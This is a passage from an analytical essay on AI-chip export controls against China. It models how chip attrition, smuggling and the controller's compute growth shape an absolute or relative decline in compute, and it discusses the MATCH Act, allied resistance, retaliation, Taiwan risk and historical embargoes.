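If the controller's computing power grows 1.3-fold a year, the ratio halves in 2.6 years without wear and 2.0 years with 9% attrition. Wear then accounts for a quarter of the decline, compared with a tenth at faster growth. If the controller only replaced its own failed chips, wear would account for the whole decline, and the ratio would halve in 7.7 years. A controller that expected a long slump in its own AI industry would therefore have more reason to care how fast its rivals' chips fail.

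### A shrinking stock that does more

Better software works against the absolute reversal even when the hardware really does shrink. If the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year, the low end of the estimates that Barnett uses, then:

useful work each year = starting level × e^(−d × t) × 3^t

If the work each chip can do triples every year and 9% of chips fail annually, the rival's stock can do 2.7 times as much work after one year and about 155 times as much after five, even though more than a third of the chips have failed by then. Two thirds of the remaining chips would have to fail every year to cancel the tripling.

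The cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of ability, according to Epoch AI. A rival under embargo would not get the full reduction, because part of it presumably comes from newer chips and stronger competition among sellers. Still, a rival that could run a useful AI model at the cut-off could probably serve many more users with it a few years later, on fewer chips.

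Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a rival whose chips could do ten times the work of today's largest training run in the same period could match the leaders for another 17 months without new chips, if none of its existing ones failed. If it lost 9% of them a year, it could keep up for 16 months. Shared improvements in software do not change this, because the leaders use them too. After that, the rival could still train better models than it had before, but it would take longer and longer to match the largest run.

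### Four cut-offs compared

The table below applies these formulas to China, starting from 2 million H100-equivalents. The four cut-offs differ in what still gets through.

- **Leaky cut-off.** Smugglers bring in 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, about as many as in 2025, and Huawei makes 500,000 with Chinese memory. Attrition is 4%.
- **Tight cut-off of chips.** The smuggling stops, and Huawei goes on making 500,000 a year. Attrition is again 4%.
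- **Cut-off of chips and tool servicing.** Huawei starts at 500,000 a year, but its output halves every two years as the factories deteriorate. Attrition is 4%.
- **Total cut-off with high attrition.** Nothing arrives, the factories stop on the first day, and 9% of chips fail each year.

Assuming that Huawei's output stays at 500,000 favors the controller, because Epoch AI expects output to reach twice that in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Times are in years, with the equivalent number of hardware generations in brackets. A generation here is 15 months, the midpoint of the 12 to 18 months that Princeton CITP gives between new GPU generations.

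| Cut-off | Absolute: to half | Absolute: to a tenth | Relative, controller ×2.5: to half | to a tenth | Relative, controller ×1.3: to half | to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | Never | Never | 1.2 (1.0) | 3.5 (2.8) | 8.1 (6.5) | 15.9 (12.7) |
| Tight, chips only | Never | Never | 1.0 (0.8) | 3.0 (2.4) | 5.3 (4.2) | 13.1 (10.5) |
| Chips and tool servicing | 32 (26) | 72 (58) | 0.9 (0.7) | 2.8 (2.2) | 3.8 (3.0) | 9.5 (7.6) |
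| Total, high attrition | 7.7 (6.2) | 26 (20) | 0.7 (0.6) | 2.3 (1.8) | 2.0 (1.6) | 6.5 (5.2) |

In the first two cases China's stock grows. Even in the third, which looks severe, the stock would keep growing for more than four years, to about 35% above its starting level, and would take 15 years to return to that starting level. For most of the period in which a government might hope to see results, the factories would still be making chips faster than the old ones failed.

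Times of several decades mean little, because they assume that chips never wear out. If we apply the wear-out curve to every chip, old and new, the third cut-off takes about 12 years to halve the stock and 17 to reduce it to a tenth. The fourth, with the higher constant rate, takes 7 and 12 years. In the first two rows, the stock still never halves. A steady supply of 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, with an average chip life of just under nine years, sustains a stock of 4.4 million, more than twice what China has in this example.

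If the controller keeps growing 2.5-fold, the choice of cut-off hardly affects the ratio. Even the leaky cut-off halves it within one hardware generation and cuts it to a tenth within three. But if growth is slower, the leaky cut-off takes four times as long as the total one to halve the ratio.

The number of chip generations a halving takes depends on what counts as a generation. Nvidia releases a main design about every two years, with the H100 in 2022, Blackwell in late 2024, Rubin in 2026 and Feynman expected in 2028. Princeton CITP's shorter interval makes sense only if it includes the improved versions in between. If a generation lasts two years, even the fastest absolute halving in the table takes about four generations.

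### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the fourth cut-off and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Absolute: years to half | Relative: months to half |
|---|---|---|
| None (9% attrition, no inflow, controller ×2.5) | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Attrition 2% | 35 | 8.9 |
| Attrition 25% | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Wear-out curve added | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Yearly inflow of 3% of the starting stock | 15 | 8.5 |
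| Yearly inflow of 9% of the starting stock | Never | 9.1 |
| Controller ×1.3 | 7.7 | 24 |
| Controller does not grow | 7.7 | 92 |

The time needed for an absolute reversal depends most on the inflow of chips, then on attrition. A leak of 3% a year doubles that time, and a leak of 9% a year prevents the reversal altogether. The time needed for a relative reversal depends almost entirely on how fast the controller's computing power grows. Raising attrition from 2% to 25% shortens it by less than two months.

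Some of these inputs are much better known than others. Past growth in world compute is the most certain, because the estimate is based largely on chip companies' reported sales, though nobody can be sure how long the growth will last. The attrition rate is based on failure records from machines no more than about seven years old. The figure for Huawei's output is an analysts' estimate, and the share of smuggling that a stricter cut-off would stop is a guess.

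China's starting stock is uncertain too. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as seems plausible, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. A smaller stock loses fewer chips a year, so the same inflow replaces a larger share of the losses.

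The weakest input is how fast chip factories would decline without service. The third cut-off assumes that their output halves every two years, but there is almost no evidence for that rate. If output halved every year instead, China's stock would return to its starting level after 8 years rather than 15, and fall to half that level after 25 rather than 32. Even if every factory stopped on the first day, halving the stock would take 17 years at 4% attrition a year, unless the chips wore out first.

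## Whether the cut-off could be kept in place

Even if China received no new chips and made none, and 9% of its chips failed each year, its computing power would take almost eight years to halve. In that time the United States would hold two presidential elections, and Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would hold elections too. Each of the five controls a part of the supply chain that the others can't quickly replace, so the cut-off would last only as long as the United States preferred it to selling and the other four either agreed or feared the United States enough to go along.

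### What each member gains and loses

The United States gains most from the cut-off, because its companies own most of the world's AI chips and want more. But some American companies also lose sales because of it. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* puts the Chinese revenue of three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, at $19 billion in 2025. The American government has also been an unreliable member of its own coalition, as its reversals over the H20 and H200 chips showed.

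South Korea has reasons both to support the cut-off and to oppose it. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China, which need machines and spare parts. But CXMT competes with them, so a ban on tools for CXMT protects their sales, and withholding HBM costs them little while other customers buy all they can make. TSMC could also sell its Chinese customers' share to others while demand is strong, but Taiwan faces a military risk that no other member shares.

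The Netherlands and Japan have the least to gain from a cut-off. Their companies would get few of the AI chips it freed up, while their toolmakers would lose a large market. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and an even bigger share of Tokyo Electron's.

These costs depend on the state of the market. ASML expects more demand in 2027 and 2028 than it can meet, and *ASML Aktie*, a German article for investors, suggests that the company could sell China's places in the queue to other customers. In a slump, there would be no queue, so ASML couldn't replace its Chinese sales this way. The chip industry has always alternated between booms and slumps, so a cut-off that lasted eight years or more would probably have to survive at least one slump.

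A cut-off also becomes more tempting to break as it starts to work, because a rival that gets fewer chips will pay more for each, as Chinese buyers already do for B300 servers. The first country to resume selling would earn the most, so every participating country has to worry that another will go first.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, is the best test so far of whether the United States can hold such a coalition together. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would stop exports of all immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China, while Dutch rules cover only some models. It would also stop exports of the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM.

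The bill would set stricter rules for the factories of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, and for Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. They could not buy any equipment subject to American law, which the bill would extend to foreign machines containing almost any American part or technology. Foreign engineers would need a licence to service the machines already there, and officials would have to refuse it.

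The amended bill would give the American government 150 days to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries to adopt the same controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. The government would then have to impose American controls on the machines of any country that had not complied, either through the Foreign Direct Product Rule or by restricting the American parts inside them. If a country complied and later relaxed its controls (the bill explicitly mentions lax licensing), the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of finding out. This requirement would make it harder for an ally to return quietly to the Chinese market, which is one of the most likely ways for a long cut-off to fail.

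The bill also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. This spares Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, and removes what might have been South Korea's strongest objection.

Michael Baumgartner, the bill's House sponsor, then offered a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Original bill | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
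| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Export licences | Officials must refuse | Officials should normally refuse |
| Servicing at the main Chinese factories | Needs a licence, which officials must refuse | Needs a licence |
| Chinese companies | Names Huawei and Hua Hong, and covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law | Names none, but still covers some through the earlier law and others by what they make |
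| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, says that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. This is too strong, because SMIC already makes AI chips with machines it owns, and the bill would not take them away.

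The five-year expiry matters more for the starvation strategy than any of the amendments. If the bill became law in December 2026 and allies took all the time the amended version allows, American controls on the allies' machines would begin in October 2027 and lapse in December 2031. In the earlier example of a cut-off of chips and tool servicing, China's stock of computing power keeps growing for more than four years, so unless Congress renewed the law, it would expire when China had about a third more than at the start.

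### The Dutch refusal

In May, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, set out his government's objections to the American bill in written answers to a member of parliament (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). He wrote that each country is responsible for its own export controls. European law also applies the same rules to all destinations and requires each application to be judged on its merits, whereas the American bill would by default refuse applications for entire countries. In June he raised these objections with Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, and members of Congress (van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026).

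Opposition to the bill has since grown. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. Germany and the EU's trade ministers have also objected. A second investors' article, also titled *ASML Aktie* (2026), reports that the Dutch want the EU to examine quickly which legal instruments could protect companies from the bill's reach.

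The Netherlands accepts the case for some controls and has its own on EUV and the best DUV machines, but it objects to Washington making the decision. European politicians also complain of a double standard, because the American government has let Nvidia sell AI chips to China while trying to stop Europeans from selling chipmaking machines there. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a more fundamental objection from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China. Allies who do not share Washington's fear of China will be hard to keep in a coalition for ten or twenty years.

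Estimates of ASML's possible losses vary. The company expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly €9 billion, to come from China, down from 29% in 2025. According to *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, an analyst at the broker Bernstein estimates that a complete ban on immersion DUV exports to China would put 16% of revenue at risk, while the bank JPMorgan estimates the effect at about 10%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15%, IO+ reports. That is much higher than the usual estimate of the service revenue at stake, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or 2 to 3% of ASML's sales this year. Dassen's figure makes more sense if it includes lost sales of new machines.

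### The defence bill

On 12 November three Republican committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. In early December the leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it, according to people who spoke to Eastland. The agreed version would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. Hindustan Times gives the allies' deadline as eight months, which matches the amended House bill. Congress had not yet voted, the final text was not public, and the White House could still ask for changes.

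These compromises would weaken a cut-off in two ways. At the current rate, ASML would sell China about €6 billion of machines and services during the eight months, and Chinese companies would have a strong incentive to buy faster. The licence requirement for servicing also lets whichever administration is in office decide whether to allow repairs, and it could offer them to China as part of a trade deal. A ban would have been more likely to make Chinese factories decline.

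Congress plans to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill as well. The Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That is long enough for a fast-growing controller to pull well ahead, but a stock that received no new chips would shrink by only about an eighth in that time, even at the high attrition rate of 9% a year.

### Choke point or spur

The case for the bill is that lithography machines are harder for China to do without than almost any other foreign input. According to IO+, FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, thinks DUV lithography is easier to control than anything else China needs to make AI chips. ASML makes most of these machines, which are too large to smuggle easily and need expert maintenance.

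Events since 2019 support this argument best for EUV. Seven years after the Dutch blocked the first sale, China has a prototype machine but has made no chips with it, and SMIC seems unable to shrink its transistors much further. For DUV, the controls came late and left gaps. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, as Chinese companies bought the machines they could still get. By one estimate, they now have more than twice as many DUV machines as at the end of 2023. A complete ban in 2022 would have left China with far fewer. Since China probably needs only a few dozen machines to make AI chips and their memory, a ban on new sales now would limit growth in its output more than its current output.

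Opponents argue that the bill would speed up China's efforts to replace foreign machines. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. Much of this rise came after the American controls of October 2022, but China had been subsidizing its chip industry since long before then, so the controls can't be the only cause. Technical difficulty also seems to affect Chinese toolmakers' progress more than foreign bans do. They have done best in etching and deposition and worst in lithography, although foreign governments restrict advanced lithography more tightly.

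The argument is stronger for the future of DUV. A ban would force Chinese factories, which have preferred ASML's machines, to buy from new Chinese toolmakers that need customers. If this brought Chinese production of 7-nanometer chips on domestic machines forward from, say, 2035 to 2032, the controller would lose three years of a cut-off that needs decades to work. But China would probably keep trying to build its own machines even without a ban. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will eventually use ASML's machines to build an industry that pushes ASML out of the market. If he is right, ASML would eventually lose its Chinese revenue even without a ban.

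The controls could also push other countries' toolmakers away from American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American components and selling them as "ITAR-free", after the name of the rules. ASML would find this much harder, since its San Diego subsidiary makes the light sources for its machines. But twenty years would give European and Japanese companies time to replace many parts.

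### Retaliation

China has already answered chip controls with controls on raw materials. In July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its DUV rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and more than half of its germanium. In December 2024, the day after the United States restricted HBM exports, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers. Neither measure stopped leading-edge fabrication, which uses mostly silicon, but makers of radio chips, night-vision equipment and optical fibre had to find other supplies.

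Rare earths gave China more leverage. It refines about 90% of them, and they go into the magnets in cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and within weeks some carmakers had to stop production lines. In October it announced much wider rules, which would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended these rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended an export rule that would have covered thousands of subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, so retaliation had halted an American control within about six weeks of its announcement.

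The Netherlands had a similar experience at the same time. In September 2025 its government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's simple but essential chips for cars. European carmakers warned that they would soon run out, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

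But retaliation also makes its targets less dependent on the country that retaliates. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for mines in Australia and found ways to use less, and over the next decade its reliance on Chinese supplies fell from about 90% to about 60%. A coalition could prepare for a long cut-off by building refineries and stockpiles, but this would take years and the rival would see it happening.

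China can also threaten individual companies. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), a set of written answers from June 2026, describes a Chinese decree against foreign laws that apply outside their own country. The decree lets Beijing take countermeasures, which may also apply abroad, and China has announced a list of foreign organizations and people who help carry out such laws. IO+ reports that companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions face heavy penalties. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML would risk Chinese penalties if it stopped honouring its service contracts and American penalties if it kept honouring them without a licence.

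Sjoerdsma has seen no sign that China plans to retaliate against the Netherlands over the bill, which he says Beijing regards as an American matter. China has good reason to be patient while the Dutch are lobbying against the bill, but it may be less patient once Dutch engineers stop coming to China.

### Taiwan

A slow cut-off also gives the rival time to attack the controller's own chip supply. TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, but most of its leading-edge production is still in Taiwan, about 160 kilometers from the Chinese mainland. China could seize the factories, destroy them with missiles or blockade the island.

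If China seized TSMC's factories, it would probably not get many chips, because the foreign parts, chemicals, software and engineers they need would stop arriving. A blockade could halt production without touching the factories, since Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel and holds only limited stocks of the natural gas that generates much of its electricity. In either case, the controller would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, and its own stock would begin to wear out like its rival's.

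The effect on the balance depends heavily on timing. Suppose that China has 2 million H100-equivalents, everyone else has 18 million, and 4% of all chips fail each year. Suppose also that nobody outside China makes AI chips after an attack, while China keeps making 500,000 H100-equivalents a year.

| Taiwan's factories stop | China's stock when they stop, as a share of everyone else's | Ten years later |
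|---|---|---|
| At once | 11% | 45% |
| After two years in which everyone else's stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.5% | 8% |

These assumptions favor China, because they ignore factories in South Korea and the United States and assume that China's own survive the war. Even so, a late attack leaves China far behind for decades, while an early one lets it close much of the gap. A rival that cared only about computing power would therefore do best to attack soon after a cut-off began. The risk of war, the economic damage and China's aims in Taiwan itself would surely weigh more in any real decision. But a complete cut-off would still remove one reason for restraint, because Chinese companies now rely on TSMC for phone processors and other chips and would no longer have that supply to lose.

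A small yearly risk also adds up over the time that an absolute reversal would take. If the chance of losing Taiwan's factories in any one year is p, the chance of losing them within T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the chance is 2% a year, it adds up to 14% over the 7.7 years of the fastest absolute halving in the earlier table, and 29% over the 17 years that halving would take at 4% attrition. If it is 5% a year, the totals are 33% over 7.7 years and 58% over 17. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, and it could change from year to year. The controller could reduce the damage by building factories elsewhere, but that also takes years, and Taiwan may not want to help, because the world's dependence on its factories gives other countries a reason to defend it.

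### Earlier embargoes

Governments have tried before to hold back a rival by denying it new technology and spare parts. The longest attempt was CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It eventually had 17 members, operated without a treaty and made decisions unanimously. It controlled goods including computers and chipmaking equipment.

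The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing. In the late 1960s it decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964, and the first Soviet copies appeared in about 1972. By the late 1980s, according to a common estimate, Soviet users had about 200,000 personal computers and Americans had more than 20 million. But the number of Soviet computers grew throughout, so the reversal was only relative to the United States. It is also uncertain how much the embargo contributed to the gap, because Soviet factories had poor quality control and planners gave them little reason to innovate.

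CoCom's controls also leaked. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers intercepted parts of an advanced American VAX computer on their way to the Soviet Union. Earlier in the decade Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had supplied the Soviets with milling machines and controls that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and other governments learned of it only years later. Such leaks did not close the gap in computing, because a few smuggled machines could not replace an industry. They would matter more if the goal were to reduce the total amount of AI computing power, because a few thousand smuggled servers a year could be enough to prevent a decline.

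The MATCH Act dispute more closely resembles a 1982 argument over a gas pipeline from Siberia. That June, President Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies that used American technology to build equipment for the pipeline. The British and French governments ordered their companies to fulfil their contracts. The United States punished some of the companies but lifted the sanctions in November. Britain and France had been allied with the United States against the Soviet Union for more than thirty years and depended on American troops, yet they defied an American order within weeks. ASML depends more on American parts than most of those companies did, so the Dutch might find defiance harder.

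Iran's F-14 fighters show how long an owner can keep complex machines working without the manufacturer. The United States delivered 79 of them before the 1979 revolution, then stopped supplying parts. Many American observers expected the fleet to be useless within a few years. Iran stripped some aircraft to repair others, learned to make parts, and bought other parts through smugglers. It flew the planes throughout its war with Iraq, and about 25 appeared together over Tehran in 1985. A few were still flying more than forty years after the embargo began. After the American navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, it scrapped many of them to keep parts from reaching Iran.

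Russian airlines have found a cut-off easier to withstand. In early 2022 Western governments banned sales of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russia, whose airlines relied on hundreds of Airbus and Boeing planes. Within months Aeroflot, the largest airline, was stripping some aircraft for parts to use in others, and traders in countries such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China were supplying more. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021 and about as many in 2024. Russia's plan to build its own replacements is far behind schedule, but smuggled parts and stripped aircraft have so far been enough to keep most people flying.

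AI chips should be even easier than these aircraft to keep running without their makers' support. A fighter needs new tires, seals and engine parts after a certain number of hours, and one missing part can ground it. Most AI chips run for years without any replacement parts, and when one fails, others can take over its work. An owner can also keep using a faulty server if software catches its errors, whereas a faulty plane may be unsafe to fly.

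But old chips lose their competitive value much faster than old aircraft. A Boeing from 2015 carries as many passengers as it did when new, and a new one is only somewhat cheaper to run, whereas a chip from 2015 does a tiny fraction of the work of a new one. The aircraft embargoes are thus good evidence that owners can resist an absolute reversal for decades, but they provide little evidence about a relative one. CoCom is the better comparison for a relative reversal, because computers were improving quickly then too.

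### Allies and domestic competitors

So far the rival has been China, which has its own chip factories. Most other countries have none that can make AI chips, so a controller could in principle limit their computing power more easily. The United States came close to restricting chip sales to some of its partners in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have let 18 allies buy AI chips freely but capped sales to most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

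Scarcity could lead to similar limits even if no one wished to harm an ally. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its defence bill in October 2025, would have made chip exporters offer their products to American customers first. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* explains that exporters would also have had to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their home markets. Eastland describes the measure as a way to put American companies ahead of Chinese ones, and Nvidia's lobbying got it removed. If the same conditions had applied to every foreign buyer, they would have limited how far a European or Indian AI company could expand abroad.

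Some allies could retaliate by withholding supplies. If South Korea stopped exporting HBM, American chip designers would run short within months. A Dutch ban on exporting lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because existing factories could keep running without new ones, but the Netherlands could also stop servicing the machines already in use. Japan used this kind of leverage against South Korea, another American ally, in July 2019. During a dispute over wartime forced labor, it tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that chipmakers need. South Korean factories kept running, and their owners found other suppliers and paid local firms to make substitutes. Japan removed the restrictions in 2023.

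India, Canada, Poland and the Gulf states have nothing comparable to withhold. They could buy from Huawei, but it would not be able to make enough chips for them all for many years. They could also stop helping to catch smugglers, which would weaken any cut-off of China. A controller that wanted to keep chips from China would therefore have good reason to keep selling to everyone else.

Domestic competitors differ from foreign rivals because they already own so much computing power. At the end of 2025 Google had more than twice as much as China had on its own soil. If Google received no more chips and lost 4% of its computing power a year, it would still have about 80% after five years, although its share of the total would shrink quickly if others kept buying. TSMC makes Google's chips, so a government or company that controlled TSMC's order book could cut off Google's supply. The US government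 has legal powers to put some orders ahead of others for national defence. A private company that refused to supply its competitors would face antitrust suits, and those competitors could lobby, go to court and appeal to voters in ways that a foreign rival cannot.

AI developers that rent their computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have much less protection, because their cloud companies could cut them off as soon as their contracts allowed, without waiting for any chip to wear out.
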